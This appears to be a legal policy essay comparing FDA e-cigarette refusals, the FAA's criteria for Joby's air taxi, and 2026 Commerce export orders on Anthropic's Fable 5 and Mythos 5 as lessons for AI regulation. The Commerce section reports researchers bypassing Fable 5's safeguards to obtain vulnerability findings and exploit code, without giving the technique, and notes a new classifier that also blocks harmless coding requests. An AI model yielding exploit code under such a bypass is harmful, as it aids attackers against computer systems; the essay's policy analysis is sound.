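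Alito had trouble finding any specific commitment on studies in the FDA's guidance, which he called "all this verbiage". He read it to mean that makers did not need a trial or a cohort study, but that without one they needed other rigorous evidence about their particular products. The FDA applied the same test when it refused the applications, so it had not changed its position.

The FDA had more difficulty explaining the July memorandum. The makers said that the FDA had secretly applied the "fatal flaw" test, noting that the agency rejected every flavoured product until well after their own refusals. The FDA answered that the memoranda had played no part in its decisions. The Court accepted this because courts presume that officials act properly unless a challenger makes a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The Court had to rely heavily on that presumption, since the FDA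 had cast doubt on its own answer by withdrawing the more flexible memorandum a day before it announced the first refusals. But the two companies would probably have failed under either memorandum, because they had no evidence that their flavours helped smokers more than tobacco flavour did.

Alito admitted that the FDA had never said "in so many words" that makers must compare their flavours with tobacco flavour. He called the requirement a "natural consequence" of guidance that stressed comparisons and singled out fruit and sweet flavours as attractive to young people. He also thought the companies had understood this, since their applications compared flavours. For example, they cited a survey of more than 69,000 adult vapers in which only 16% most often used tobacco, menthol or mint.

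This part of the opinion is the least convincing. In 2019 the FDA advised e-liquid makers to compare their products with others of similar nicotine content and flavour. A company selling a blueberry liquid would naturally have taken that to mean other fruit liquids. The survey shows which flavours vapers like, not which ones help smokers quit, so it is poor evidence that the companies knew what the FDA wanted. Alito had a better argument in the Act itself. If a flavour attracts teenagers, the FDA has to ask what it does for adult smokers that a flavour less attractive to teenagers would not.

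The companies also lost their argument about device type. The FDA had said which products it would pursue first, but it had never promised to leave refillable devices alone. Even if it had changed its position, it had a good reason, because teenagers had moved from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposables, which suggested that they were choosing products for their flavour. The companies could not claim long reliance either, since these were among the first decisions the FDA had made under this power.

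Alito described the FDA as "feeling its way toward a final stance" and as unable or unwilling to say precisely what applicants had to provide. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but rejected that description in a concurrence. She thought the FDA had reasonably left makers some choice about the form of their evidence, and that makers should have expected to need good science for products that so many teenagers used.

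Whichever of them is right about the FDA's motives, an agency that makes few firm commitments is less likely to contradict them later. If an AI regulator published guidance saying only that it welcomed "a range of testing approaches", a developer whose approach it then refused would lose at the first step, because the refusal wouldn't contradict the guidance. The developer would have a much stronger case if the guidance had said that two independent testing teams would normally be enough, so officials who have read this decision may hesitate to be that specific.

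### The marketing plans that nobody read

The FDA no longer defended its handling of the fourth subject, marketing plans. It had told makers that these plans were critical but then did not evaluate them "for the sake of efficiency", because no plan it had seen had reduced the appeal to young people enough. The companies' plans included age checks by an outside firm and limits on how much a customer could buy. The FDA argued that ignoring them had made no difference, since it later read nearly identical plans from other companies and denied their applications too.

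Two principles conflicted in this case. Under the first Chenery decision, a court that rejects an agency's reasons normally sends the case back to the agency. But the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", which means they should not overturn a decision over a harmless mistake. The Fifth Circuit had held that an agency's mistake is harmless only if the law would have required the same decision anyway.

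Alito thought this too strict, because a mistake can also be harmless when it clearly "had no bearing" on the procedure or the decision, as when one of many factual findings is wrong. He also had doubts about the FDA's argument, since the FDA had named no case in which the Court had excused an agency's legal error because the agency later reached the same result under the correct law. He quoted Judge Friendly, who wrote in 1969 that a court should generally send a case back even if it sees a strong possibility that the agency will reach the same result. The Court then returned the question to the Fifth Circuit without saying how that court should decide it.

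The Fifth Circuit apparently never had to answer that question. In July 2025 the FDA put the two companies' applications back under review, along with those of five others, to consider the marketing plans, according to Vaping360's *New MDO Appeal Challenges Undeclared FDA Flavor Ban*. By then the two companies had waited almost five years.

### Whether the flavour standard needed public comment

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA could require the flavour comparison without making a rule. The companies had raised that question only in passing, so the Court expressed "no view on its merits". But Alito repeated the principle of the second Chenery decision, that agencies are "generally free" to develop standards by rule or by individual order unless Congress has said otherwise. He relied on that principle to explain why the FDA did not have to spell out its comparison in advance.

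Other makers soon raised the same issue, and in the summer of 2026 the Fifth Circuit gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. In June, in VDX Distro v. FDA, a case about menthol products, the court considered whether the comparison was a "tobacco product standard", a general standard that requires public comment under the Tobacco Control Act (Fifth Circuit, 2026). FDA Law Blog reports that the court held the comparison was "a balancing test, not a ban", because the FDA was only applying the Act's public health test and had set no strict rule about what a product could contain.

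On 19 August another panel ruled for the makers in Vertigo Vapor v. FDA, vacating the refusals and sending them back in an opinion by Smith (2026). WLF (2026), a legal foundation that had filed a brief for one of the makers, says the panel accepted that the FDA had neither unlawfully changed its position nor set a tobacco product standard. But the panel held that the comparison was a substantive rule under the Administrative Procedure Act and so needed public comment. The two rulings are compatible only because they concern different statutes.

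According to Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials*, the panel reasoned that staff had no discretion to approve an application that lacked the comparison, that the requirement applied to an unlimited class of future applicants, and that in practice it had banned e-cigarettes in flavours other than tobacco.

The second reason would count equally against every precedent, since every precedent applies to an unlimited class of future parties, as Judge Reinhardt had objected in the Oregon car dealer's case. The third is overstated, since the FDA had authorised some menthol products in 2024. The first is more serious, because an applicant gains nothing from the right to contest a standard in its own case if reviewers must refuse whenever one kind of evidence is missing. The Supreme Court's finding that the FDA had not applied a rigid "fatal flaw" test does not settle this,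 because that finding concerned the type of study. Even under the more flexible memorandum of 17 August, a study had to compare flavoured products with tobacco-flavoured ones.

Still, Vertigo Vapor goes further than earlier cases. The FDA had real applications to decide, which the Fish and Wildlife Service did not have when it issued its elephant findings. The FDA also applied the comparison to the companies before it, which the Labor Board had not done in Excelsior. The refusals depended on the comparison, so they would have met the Sixth Circuit's test in Brown-Forman. If a standard that passes all these tests is still a rule, an agency that decides many similar applications consistently risks making one by accident.

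Other courts have ruled differently. Nine days before Vertigo Vapor, the Ninth Circuit upheld the FDA's refusal of candy- and fruit-flavoured products from Drip More, which had not shown that its flavours gave adult smokers an added benefit (Eslinger, *9th Circ. Backs FDA's Denial Of Fruit-, Candy-Flavored Vapes*, 2026). It soon ruled the same way in another maker's case, finding that the FDA had properly adopted its comparison (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products*, 2026). The Fourth Circuit rejected a similar challenge in November (Curley, *4th Circ. Won't Undo FDA Denial Of Flavored Vape Sales*, 2026). The Supreme Court may well have to decide the question it avoided in 2025.

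A maker that wins in the Fifth Circuit still needs authorisation under the Act to sell its product. The FDA must "rethink" its standard or adopt it through notice and comment, according to Spencer Fane's *Fifth Circuit Determines FDA's E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026). The agency could easily have proposed the flavour comparison and asked for comments years earlier, during its rulemaking on the contents of applications, which was open from 2019 until October 2021. The Fifth Circuit upheld the resulting rule in February 2026, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA's Vape Rule* (2026), although the makers had challenged it mainly over its effect on small businesses.

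### What the first decisions taught other applicants

The first refusals were much clearer than the guidance. In them, the FDA named the two kinds of study most likely to succeed. It also enclosed a long technical review of how flavours attract young people with the refusals it sent to Triton and Vapetasia. A company planning a new product could use such a decision to design a trial.

Companies that had already applied could do very little in response to the FDA's first decisions. The application deadline had passed almost a year before, and the FDA refused Triton and Vapetasia too soon after announcing those decisions for anyone to recruit smokers, follow them for months and report the results. Justice Black's idea that a single case advertises the law to the trade works only if companies still have time to respond.

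A refusal also shows later applicants only what was not enough. Makers learned in 2021 that they had to show a greater benefit from their flavour than from tobacco flavour, but they needed an approval to learn how much greater. The first approval, for Vuse cartridges, did not help because those were tobacco-flavoured, the kind of product that other flavours were compared against. The FDA did not authorise any other flavour until June 2024, when it accepted four menthol products from NJOY.

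The FDA's internal papers contained some of the information applicants most wanted, including the two memoranda and the form on which reviewers marked whether an application contained a trial, a cohort study or other evidence. The makers used these papers in court, long after they could have helped anyone prepare an application. Federal law also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so a later applicant may learn that a rival's study satisfied the FDA without seeing enough of it to design a similar one.

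An AI regulator would receive far fewer applications than the FDA did, so it would have less justification for reviewing them with a checklist. It could still repeat the FDA's mistake if a new law made every developer file a safety case by the same date. Developers would have to write their safety cases before the regulator had decided any, and the first decision would then set the standard for those already filed. The regulator could avoid much of this unfairness by deciding one or two applications first, publishing as much of its reasoning as security allowed, and letting the other developers add evidence before it decided theirs.

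## Powered-lift aircraft and public comment on the first applicants' criteria

The FDA showed what evidence it required for flavoured e-cigarettes mainly by refusing applications. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, had a similar gap in its rules when companies applied to certify electric air taxis. The FAA wrote a separate standard for each of the first designs and took public comment on the draft, but it settled whether the aircraft met the standard with the company alone. The first standard took 16 months to go from proposal to final text and changed a good deal in that time.

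### An aircraft that fitted none of the rules

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The applicant normally has to show that the design meets published airworthiness rules, such as part 23 for small aeroplanes or part 27 for small helicopters. Powered-lift aircraft take off and land vertically like helicopters but cruise on fixed wings like aeroplanes, and the FAA had no airworthiness rules specifically for them.

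The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) gives the FAA two ways to fill gaps of this kind:

- **Special conditions** are for an aircraft that belongs to an existing category but has a "novel or unusual design feature" that the rules do not adequately cover. The FAA writes extra requirements for that feature, under a provision that appears in CFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2012).
- **Special class criteria** are for an aircraft that has no category. Under section 21.17(b), in the current text at eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the FAA picks the existing requirements that suit the specific design. It can also write new criteria that provide "an equivalent level of safety".

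The FAA first planned to treat winged electric air taxis as small aeroplanes with special conditions. According to The Air Current, the agency switched to the special class procedure in April 2022, so it had to develop criteria for each model. By then Joby, a Californian manufacturer, had been waiting for more than three years.

The procedure that Joby went through works like this:

1. The FAA drafts criteria for one design and publishes them in the Federal Register with its reasons.
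2. Anyone may comment.
3. The FAA answers the comments and publishes final criteria.
4. The company proposes a way to prove that its aircraft meets each criterion, which the FAA calls a means of compliance. The FAA accepts it or asks for something else.
5. The company carries out the tests and analysis, and the FAA decides whether to issue the certificate.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, granting the certificate is an order, like any other licensing decision. The criteria look more like a rule, which can apply to a single company. The FAA published Joby's final criteria in the rules section of the Federal Register.

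The FAA probably did not have to seek public comment on the criteria. Section 21.17(b) does not mention comment, and section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip the published notice if it names everyone subject to a rule and they actually know about it, so the FAA could arguably have settled the criteria with Joby alone.

### Who commented on Joby's aircraft

Joby's JAS4-1 carries a pilot and four passengers and has six tilting electric engines. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022), the proposal of 8 November, explained why the agency had kept, changed or added each group of requirements. The aviation news service AIN (2022) reported that the FAA had never before shown its specific requirements for this class of aircraft.

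The FAA originally allowed 30 days for comments. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked for two more weeks to help the two agencies align their criteria, and the FAA (2022) agreed, which made the period 44 days.

The FAA's final *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) lists 46 commenters, including 31 named organisations. Six were foreign regulators, from the European Union, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Japan and China. Airbus, the Air Line Pilots Association and several companies developing similar aircraft, including Archer, Beta, Lilium and Volocopter, also commented. By comparison, the Labor Board heard from eight outside groups in Excelsior, all of which it had invited.

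Joby's rivals had a strong reason to comment, because they could expect the FAA to set similar requirements for them. They could also have used their comments to make Joby's approval harder. The FAA's replies mostly refer to "one commenter" or "several commenters", so readers have to check the letters in the public docket to find out whether a competitor asked for a stricter requirement.

### What the comments changed

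The most useful change was probably to the term for losing thrust, which the FAA had taken from older rules that assume the main danger is an engine stopping. Commenters asked what it meant for an aircraft whose computers balance six engines to keep it stable and steer it. The FAA agreed that the term was inadequate, because a fault could also make an engine produce more thrust than the pilot wanted or leave it pointing the wrong way. The final criteria require Joby to plan for a "critical change of thrust", the failure or combination of failures that most harms performance or handling, unless Joby shows that this is extremely improbable. The change affects the requirements for take-off, climb and landing.

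Airbus, EASA, the pilots' association and others wanted a higher safety target. The FAA responded with two levels of approval. At the "essential" level, the aircraft must be able to keep flying under control and land after such a failure, though not necessarily at the planned site. At the "increased" level, it must be able to reach its destination or an alternate landing site. Joby can choose either level, so the higher one is optional, although the commenters had wanted a higher minimum.

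Some changes were much narrower. The draft required the aircraft to land safely in wind but did not specify a wind speed. The final version requires it to stay controllable in vertical flight in winds of up to at least 17 knots from any direction, which is consistent with the helicopter rules. The FAA also added protection against baggage fires, which it had largely overlooked in the draft.

Public comments also led the FAA to loosen the standard in one respect. The FAA had proposed requiring a device to warn birds away, partly because the JAS4-1 is so quiet that birds might not hear it coming. After commenters objected, the agency decided that the evidence for such devices was too weak to justify requiring one. It kept the requirement that the aircraft withstand hitting a 2.2-pound bird.

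The FAA refused other requests outright. Several commenters wanted the aircraft to carry equipment that monitors its structure in service, to check the assumptions behind the design. The FAA replied that its task was to match the level of safety set by existing rules, which don't require such monitoring of critical parts. That is a reasonable reading of section 21.17(b), but under that reading, public comments could not easily raise the standard above the one for ordinary aircraft, even where a new design might justify a higher one.

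One change resulted more from a meeting than from the comment period. From 31 October to 2 November 2023, more than ten months after comments closed, the FAA met EASA to discuss standards for powered-lift aircraft in general. It then added a sentence requiring Joby to prevent any single failure from having a catastrophic effect on the aircraft. Several commenters had asked for something similar, and the FAA disclosed the meeting in its final document, but EASA had a second chance to influence the text that the public did not.

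### What 16 months bought

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Joby applies for a type certificate | 2 November 2018 | – |
| The FAA publishes proposed criteria | 8 November 2022 | 4 years |
| Comments close | 22 December 2022 | 44 days |
| The FAA publishes final criteria | 8 March 2024 | 14½ months |
| The criteria take effect | 8 April 2024 | 1 month |

The public stage, from proposal to final criteria, lasted 486 days, a quarter of the time between Joby's application and the final criteria. The public could comment for only 44 of those days, and the FAA spent the rest working through the comments and consulting EASA.

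Not all of the 16 months was delay caused by comment. The FAA would eventually have had to work out what a loss of thrust meant for this aircraft, and finding the problem during testing could have cost Joby more. Joby could presumably continue development while the FAA worked, but it risked designing to a requirement that might change. When the FAA issued general guidance in July 2025, another 16 months after the final criteria, Joby still had no certificate and said it was "pushing through the final stages", according to Niles in *FAA Issues Certification Blueprint To AAM Manufacturers*. Comment was clearly not the only slow part of the process.

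The four years before the proposal are harder to defend. For most of that time the FAA was planning to use a different procedure, and nobody outside the agency could comment on a standard it had not yet published.

### From two aircraft to a general standard

The FAA wrote at the end of Joby's criteria that they were "not a standard of general applicability". That was legally true, but the FAA had already proposed similar criteria for Archer's Model M001 in December 2022, according to the trade association NBAA (2022). The FAA later finalized those too, in its *Airworthiness Criteria* for that aircraft.

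Three months after finishing Joby's criteria, the FAA proposed a general version. Its *Draft Advisory Circular for the Type Certification of Powered-lift* (2024) announced draft guidance that drew on the agency's experience with the recent applications, and gave the public 60 days to comment. The FAA issued the final guidance, *Type Certification*, on 18 July 2025, about 13 months after the draft.

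The guidance contains ready-made criteria for battery-powered aircraft that weigh no more than 12,500 pounds and carry up to six passengers. They include the two performance levels that the FAA created in response to public comments on Joby's aircraft, so those comments also shaped what the FAA expects of later applicants.

A later applicant whose design fits the ready-made criteria can use them without another round of comment. If the design needs different or additional criteria, the FAA will publish those for comment. An applicant may also propose criteria from another company's approved design, though the FAA should first check whether newer technology, experience in service or changes to its rules have made those criteria outdated.

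Warwick reported in *FAA Streamlines eVTOL Certification With New Advisory Circular* that this should make it easier for new applicants to agree on a standard with the FAA. *FAA Clears eVTOL Certification Path with Powered-lift Rules* (Alcock, 2025) quotes an interview in which one industry figure went further and welcomed "certification by regulation, not exception". But the guidance is not a regulation. The FAA describes it as voluntary and not legally binding, and an applicant may propose an alternative.

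Most applicants will probably use the ready-made criteria, since proposing others could mean another long wait. But outsiders could challenge the terms before the FAA approved anything, and again before it extended them to later applicants, so a company that did not exist in 2022 could still comment in 2024.

### The part that stayed private

Most of the criteria state a result that the aircraft must achieve and leave the method of proving it to the means of compliance. The FAA says that each means of compliance will be "a detailed design standard", so the means of compliance will contain much of the real standard. The agency had not yet accepted any industry standards for powered-lift aircraft, so it would settle Joby's means of compliance through issue papers, which are working documents between the agency and the applicant. It dismissed comments on means of compliance as out of scope.

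That left some of the commenters' hardest questions unanswered in public. Commenters wanted specific battery requirements to cover dangers such as spreading fire and toxic gas leaks. The FAA replied that its broader criteria already covered these dangers and that it would develop means of compliance tailored to Joby's aircraft. When others asked what margin one of the engine criteria required, the FAA said it would set the margin much as it does for conventional engines.

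Some of this secrecy is justified, because a company's test methods can reveal its design. The FAA also let commenters keep commercial information out of the docket. But public comment on a goal is less useful if the agency later accepts weak proof that a company has met it. In an AI scheme, the public might help decide that a model's safeguards must withstand skilled attackers, while the agency and the developer privately agree on how many hours of testing would prove that they do.

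The time it takes to approve a design is a bigger obstacle to copying the FAA. Joby's design had been in the approval process for more than six and a half years by July 2025, and the 16-month public stage took up about a fifth of that time. Frontier AI developers often replace a model within months. If a regulator took 16 months to settle the criteria for one model, the developer might stop selling that model before the criteria took effect.

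Writing criteria that apply to more than one product would help. The FAA did this on a small scale when it said that Joby's criteria would also cover any aircraft model Joby later added to its certificate, if the criteria were still appropriate. It did this on a larger scale with its 2025 guidance, which lets later applicants skip the comment period if their aircraft are similar enough. An AI regulator would find similarity harder to judge, because a new AI model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked, even if the company sells it the same way with the same safeguards.

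## The 2026 Commerce orders on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cleared them again within 18 days. It acted through private letters to Anthropic and did not ask for public comment. The FAA, by contrast, spent 16 months taking and answering public comments on the criteria for one aircraft. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic had few of the protections that courts gave the companies in the earlier cases.

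### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework that would let developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

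Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the disagreement over how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could find.

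At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which uses such letters to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

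| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials in Washington |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask Lutnick what standard he applied |
| 23 June | Legion, a company that uses Fable 5, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
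| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

### The legal basis that Commerce claimed

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines.

The first was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Commerce may impose interim controls on them, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

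The second was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, notify a company individually that it needs a licence for specific exports. To do this, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries. The published regulation names six countries, including China and Russia, and also covers a group that includes Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications under this provision with a presumption of denial, so requiring Anthropic to apply for a licence was close to refusing it one.

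Commerce had sent such letters before, mostly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says these letters often come before broader public restrictions and calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. His order also covered people from every country, which the government could defend by saying that a Chinese agent can pose as a Canadian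 customer. That might justify checking customers' identities, but it is a poor reason to lock out Anthropic's own engineers, whose identities the company already knows.

### Whether using a model is an export

A user abroad sends Fable 5 a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It is therefore doubtful whether Anthropic has exported anything.

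Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using a model is probably not a deemed export, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

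BIS had taken the same general view of cloud computing. It said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have widely relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote. A pending bill would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors did not think BIS already had it.

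Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories do this to Claude. The essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover a program's source code from its compiled version, yet the regulations exclude compiled code from deemed exports. Even if distillation is the more serious threat, it takes so many queries that it would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use much better than a ban on every foreign user.

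Rozenshtein also suggested that a model's answer explaining how to attack a computer system might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

Rozenshtein thought the order had a "facially plausible legal framework", but he wrote that on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The lawyers who read the letter afterwards were more doubtful. Commerce had a reasonable argument about foreign employees who handle the model weights, because weights are the easiest thing to classify as technology, but its argument about ordinary customers looks weak.

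### What the export exemption removes

A weak legal argument matters less if nobody can test it in court. Section 4821 provides that functions exercised under the export control statute are not subject to sections 551, 553 to 559 or 701 to 706 of title 5, with two exceptions that do not matter here. The text is in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024). It removes almost everything that the earlier cases were about:

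- Without section 551, there is little point in arguing that a letter is really a rule, because the Act's definitions do not apply.
- Without section 553, Commerce need not publish a proposal or take comments, even if it writes a general regulation.
- Without section 555, it need not give the brief statement of reasons that normally goes with a denial.
- Without section 706, a court cannot set the decision aside as arbitrary or capricious.

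The last of these would matter most to the next developer. Even if its safeguards matched Anthropic's, the developer could not use the June clearance to make Commerce explain a refusal, because the duty to explain comes from arbitrary-or-capricious review.

Export controls have long had this exemption. The Administrative Conference described licensing decisions under the previous statute as "final and unreviewable". But Congress also said then, in the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, that it wanted export regulations published in draft, with a meaningful opportunity for comment, "to the extent practicable". Section 4821 contains no such statement. It requires the President to notify two congressional committees before changing the export regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't change them.

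One respectable argument for public comment still remains, based on the provision that Lutnick cited. Section 4817 allows interim controls on technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must "include a notice and comment period". Section 4821 waives the comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act but does not mention the one in Section 4817.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised the point in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the public process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip that step. They also asked whether Commerce would take comments before applying the control to other developers.

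Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said at a House hearing in July that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters don't require the approvals from other departments that licence applications do. His answer explains how BIS sends a letter, but not how the government identified the models as a technology that section 4817 lets it control.

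A court might never require Commerce to give a better explanation. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), the D.C. Circuit heard a case brought by a Chinese textile company that Commerce had barred from receiving American exports over alleged forced labour. The company could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. It could only argue that Commerce had acted "ultra vires", a type of claim the court had earlier likened to "a Hail Mary pass". Such a claim must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute.

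The company pointed out that the provision on listing foreign parties mentions threats such as weapons and terrorism but not human rights. Judge Gregory Katsas replied that another provision lets Commerce take any other lawful action necessary to carry out the statute. He added that courts should give the executive extra deference on national security and foreign policy.

This would make it uncertain whether a court could hear Anthropic's best arguments. Anthropic's objection that the military intelligence provision covers only certain countries rests on a regulation, and Katsas doubted that a court could hear an ultra vires claim about a regulation. Much of the argument over what counts as a release has the same problem. The missing comment period is a better basis for an ultra vires claim, because a statute requires one in mandatory language. The government would presumably answer that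 the military intelligence regulation, or the broad provision that defeated the textile company, separately authorized the letter.

Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows the difference ordinary review can make. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government had to give the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California the administrative record behind those actions, a record the judge called "slim". No court ever saw a record for the June letter. Review does not guarantee a win, however. A divided D.C. Circuit panel later accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

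### What Commerce required and what Anthropic reported

Most details of the clearance terms come from Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, and Lutnick announced the final withdrawal in a short post on X.

| Subject | What Commerce stated | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Appropriate safeguards were in place for the partial return of Mythos 5 | A new classifier blocks the technique Amazon found in over 99% of cases |
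| Future models | Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" | It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards |
| Misuse | No specific term | It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share threat reports before publishing them |
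| Research | No specific term | It will provide staff and computing power for joint work |
| New restrictions | Commerce may change the licence requirements or the list of approved organisations | No specific term |

The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it is little evidence of how well the safeguards would stop an attack nobody has tried.

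Anthropic also wrote that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that included the old safeguards, the researchers' opinion cannot explain why Commerce shut the model down. Yet when members of Congress asked Kessler who had analysed the risk, he pointed to the same office. The public statements don't show whether the office saw a danger that Anthropic left out of its account or Lutnick gave more weight to something else.

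It is also unclear whether Commerce demanded the new classifier. Anthropic says it trained the classifier while working closely with the government. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and he based the withdrawal on an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that something had changed, and the classifier is the obvious candidate. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that nobody had made clear which changes or assurances persuaded officials.

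The other promises are even harder to classify, because Anthropic described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Some may have been conditions of clearance, and others may not have been. A later developer could not tell from the post which ones it had to match.

Lutnick stated one term plainly in the letter of 26 June: "I reserve the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements". The withdrawal four days later ended the licence requirements but gave Anthropic little security, since Commerce could impose new ones by sending another letter.

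### Legion's lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion, an American company that builds software for lawyers. Legion employed Canadian programmers who worked from Canada. It sued in the federal trial court in Washington (Legion LegalTech v. United States, No. 1:26-cv-02225) and said it had instantly lost "the latest tool at the center of its development", as quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

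Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute. It also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which a separate emergency powers law protects from control. This argument mattered even though Lutnick had not relied on that law, because section 4817 bars Commerce from using the section to control any technology that the emergency powers law exempts. The government could have answered that a model is not informational material, or that the military intelligence regulation was enough to support the letter.

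The case ended without a ruling. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the controls. Anthropic had even less reason to go to court once it had its models back. During the negotiations it had said it was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter quickly. The Labor Board's voter list requirement did reach the Supreme Court, after a later employer refused to comply. A later AI developer could also refuse to comply with a Commerce letter, but it would risk criminal penalties and face the same limits on review.

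### Whether one clearance set a standard

The case gave other developers a strong reason to show their next models to the government before release, if they could. Anthropic had released a model, disagreed with officials about a flaw and lost the use of its product for more than two weeks.

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had already previewed their capabilities to the government and, at officials' request, was limiting the first release to a few partners whose involvement it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". Mayer Brown quotes the announcement without naming the company.

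Both releases began with a limited group of partners known to the government, but OpenAI may have been following the executive order rather than the Anthropic case. The order had proposed early government access and trusted partners ten days before Anthropic received its first letter. The letter probably still made the voluntary process harder to refuse. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

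The Anthropic letters were, in Justice Black's phrase, an advertisement to the trade. They made Commerce's power clear but gave other developers very little idea of how to satisfy the department. No published document states how much a safeguard must block, how many people must test it or which capabilities make a model too dangerous to release without one. The four members of Congress had asked for those criteria, but the later clearance statements did not include them.

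How the government treated other models makes it even harder to find a standard. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

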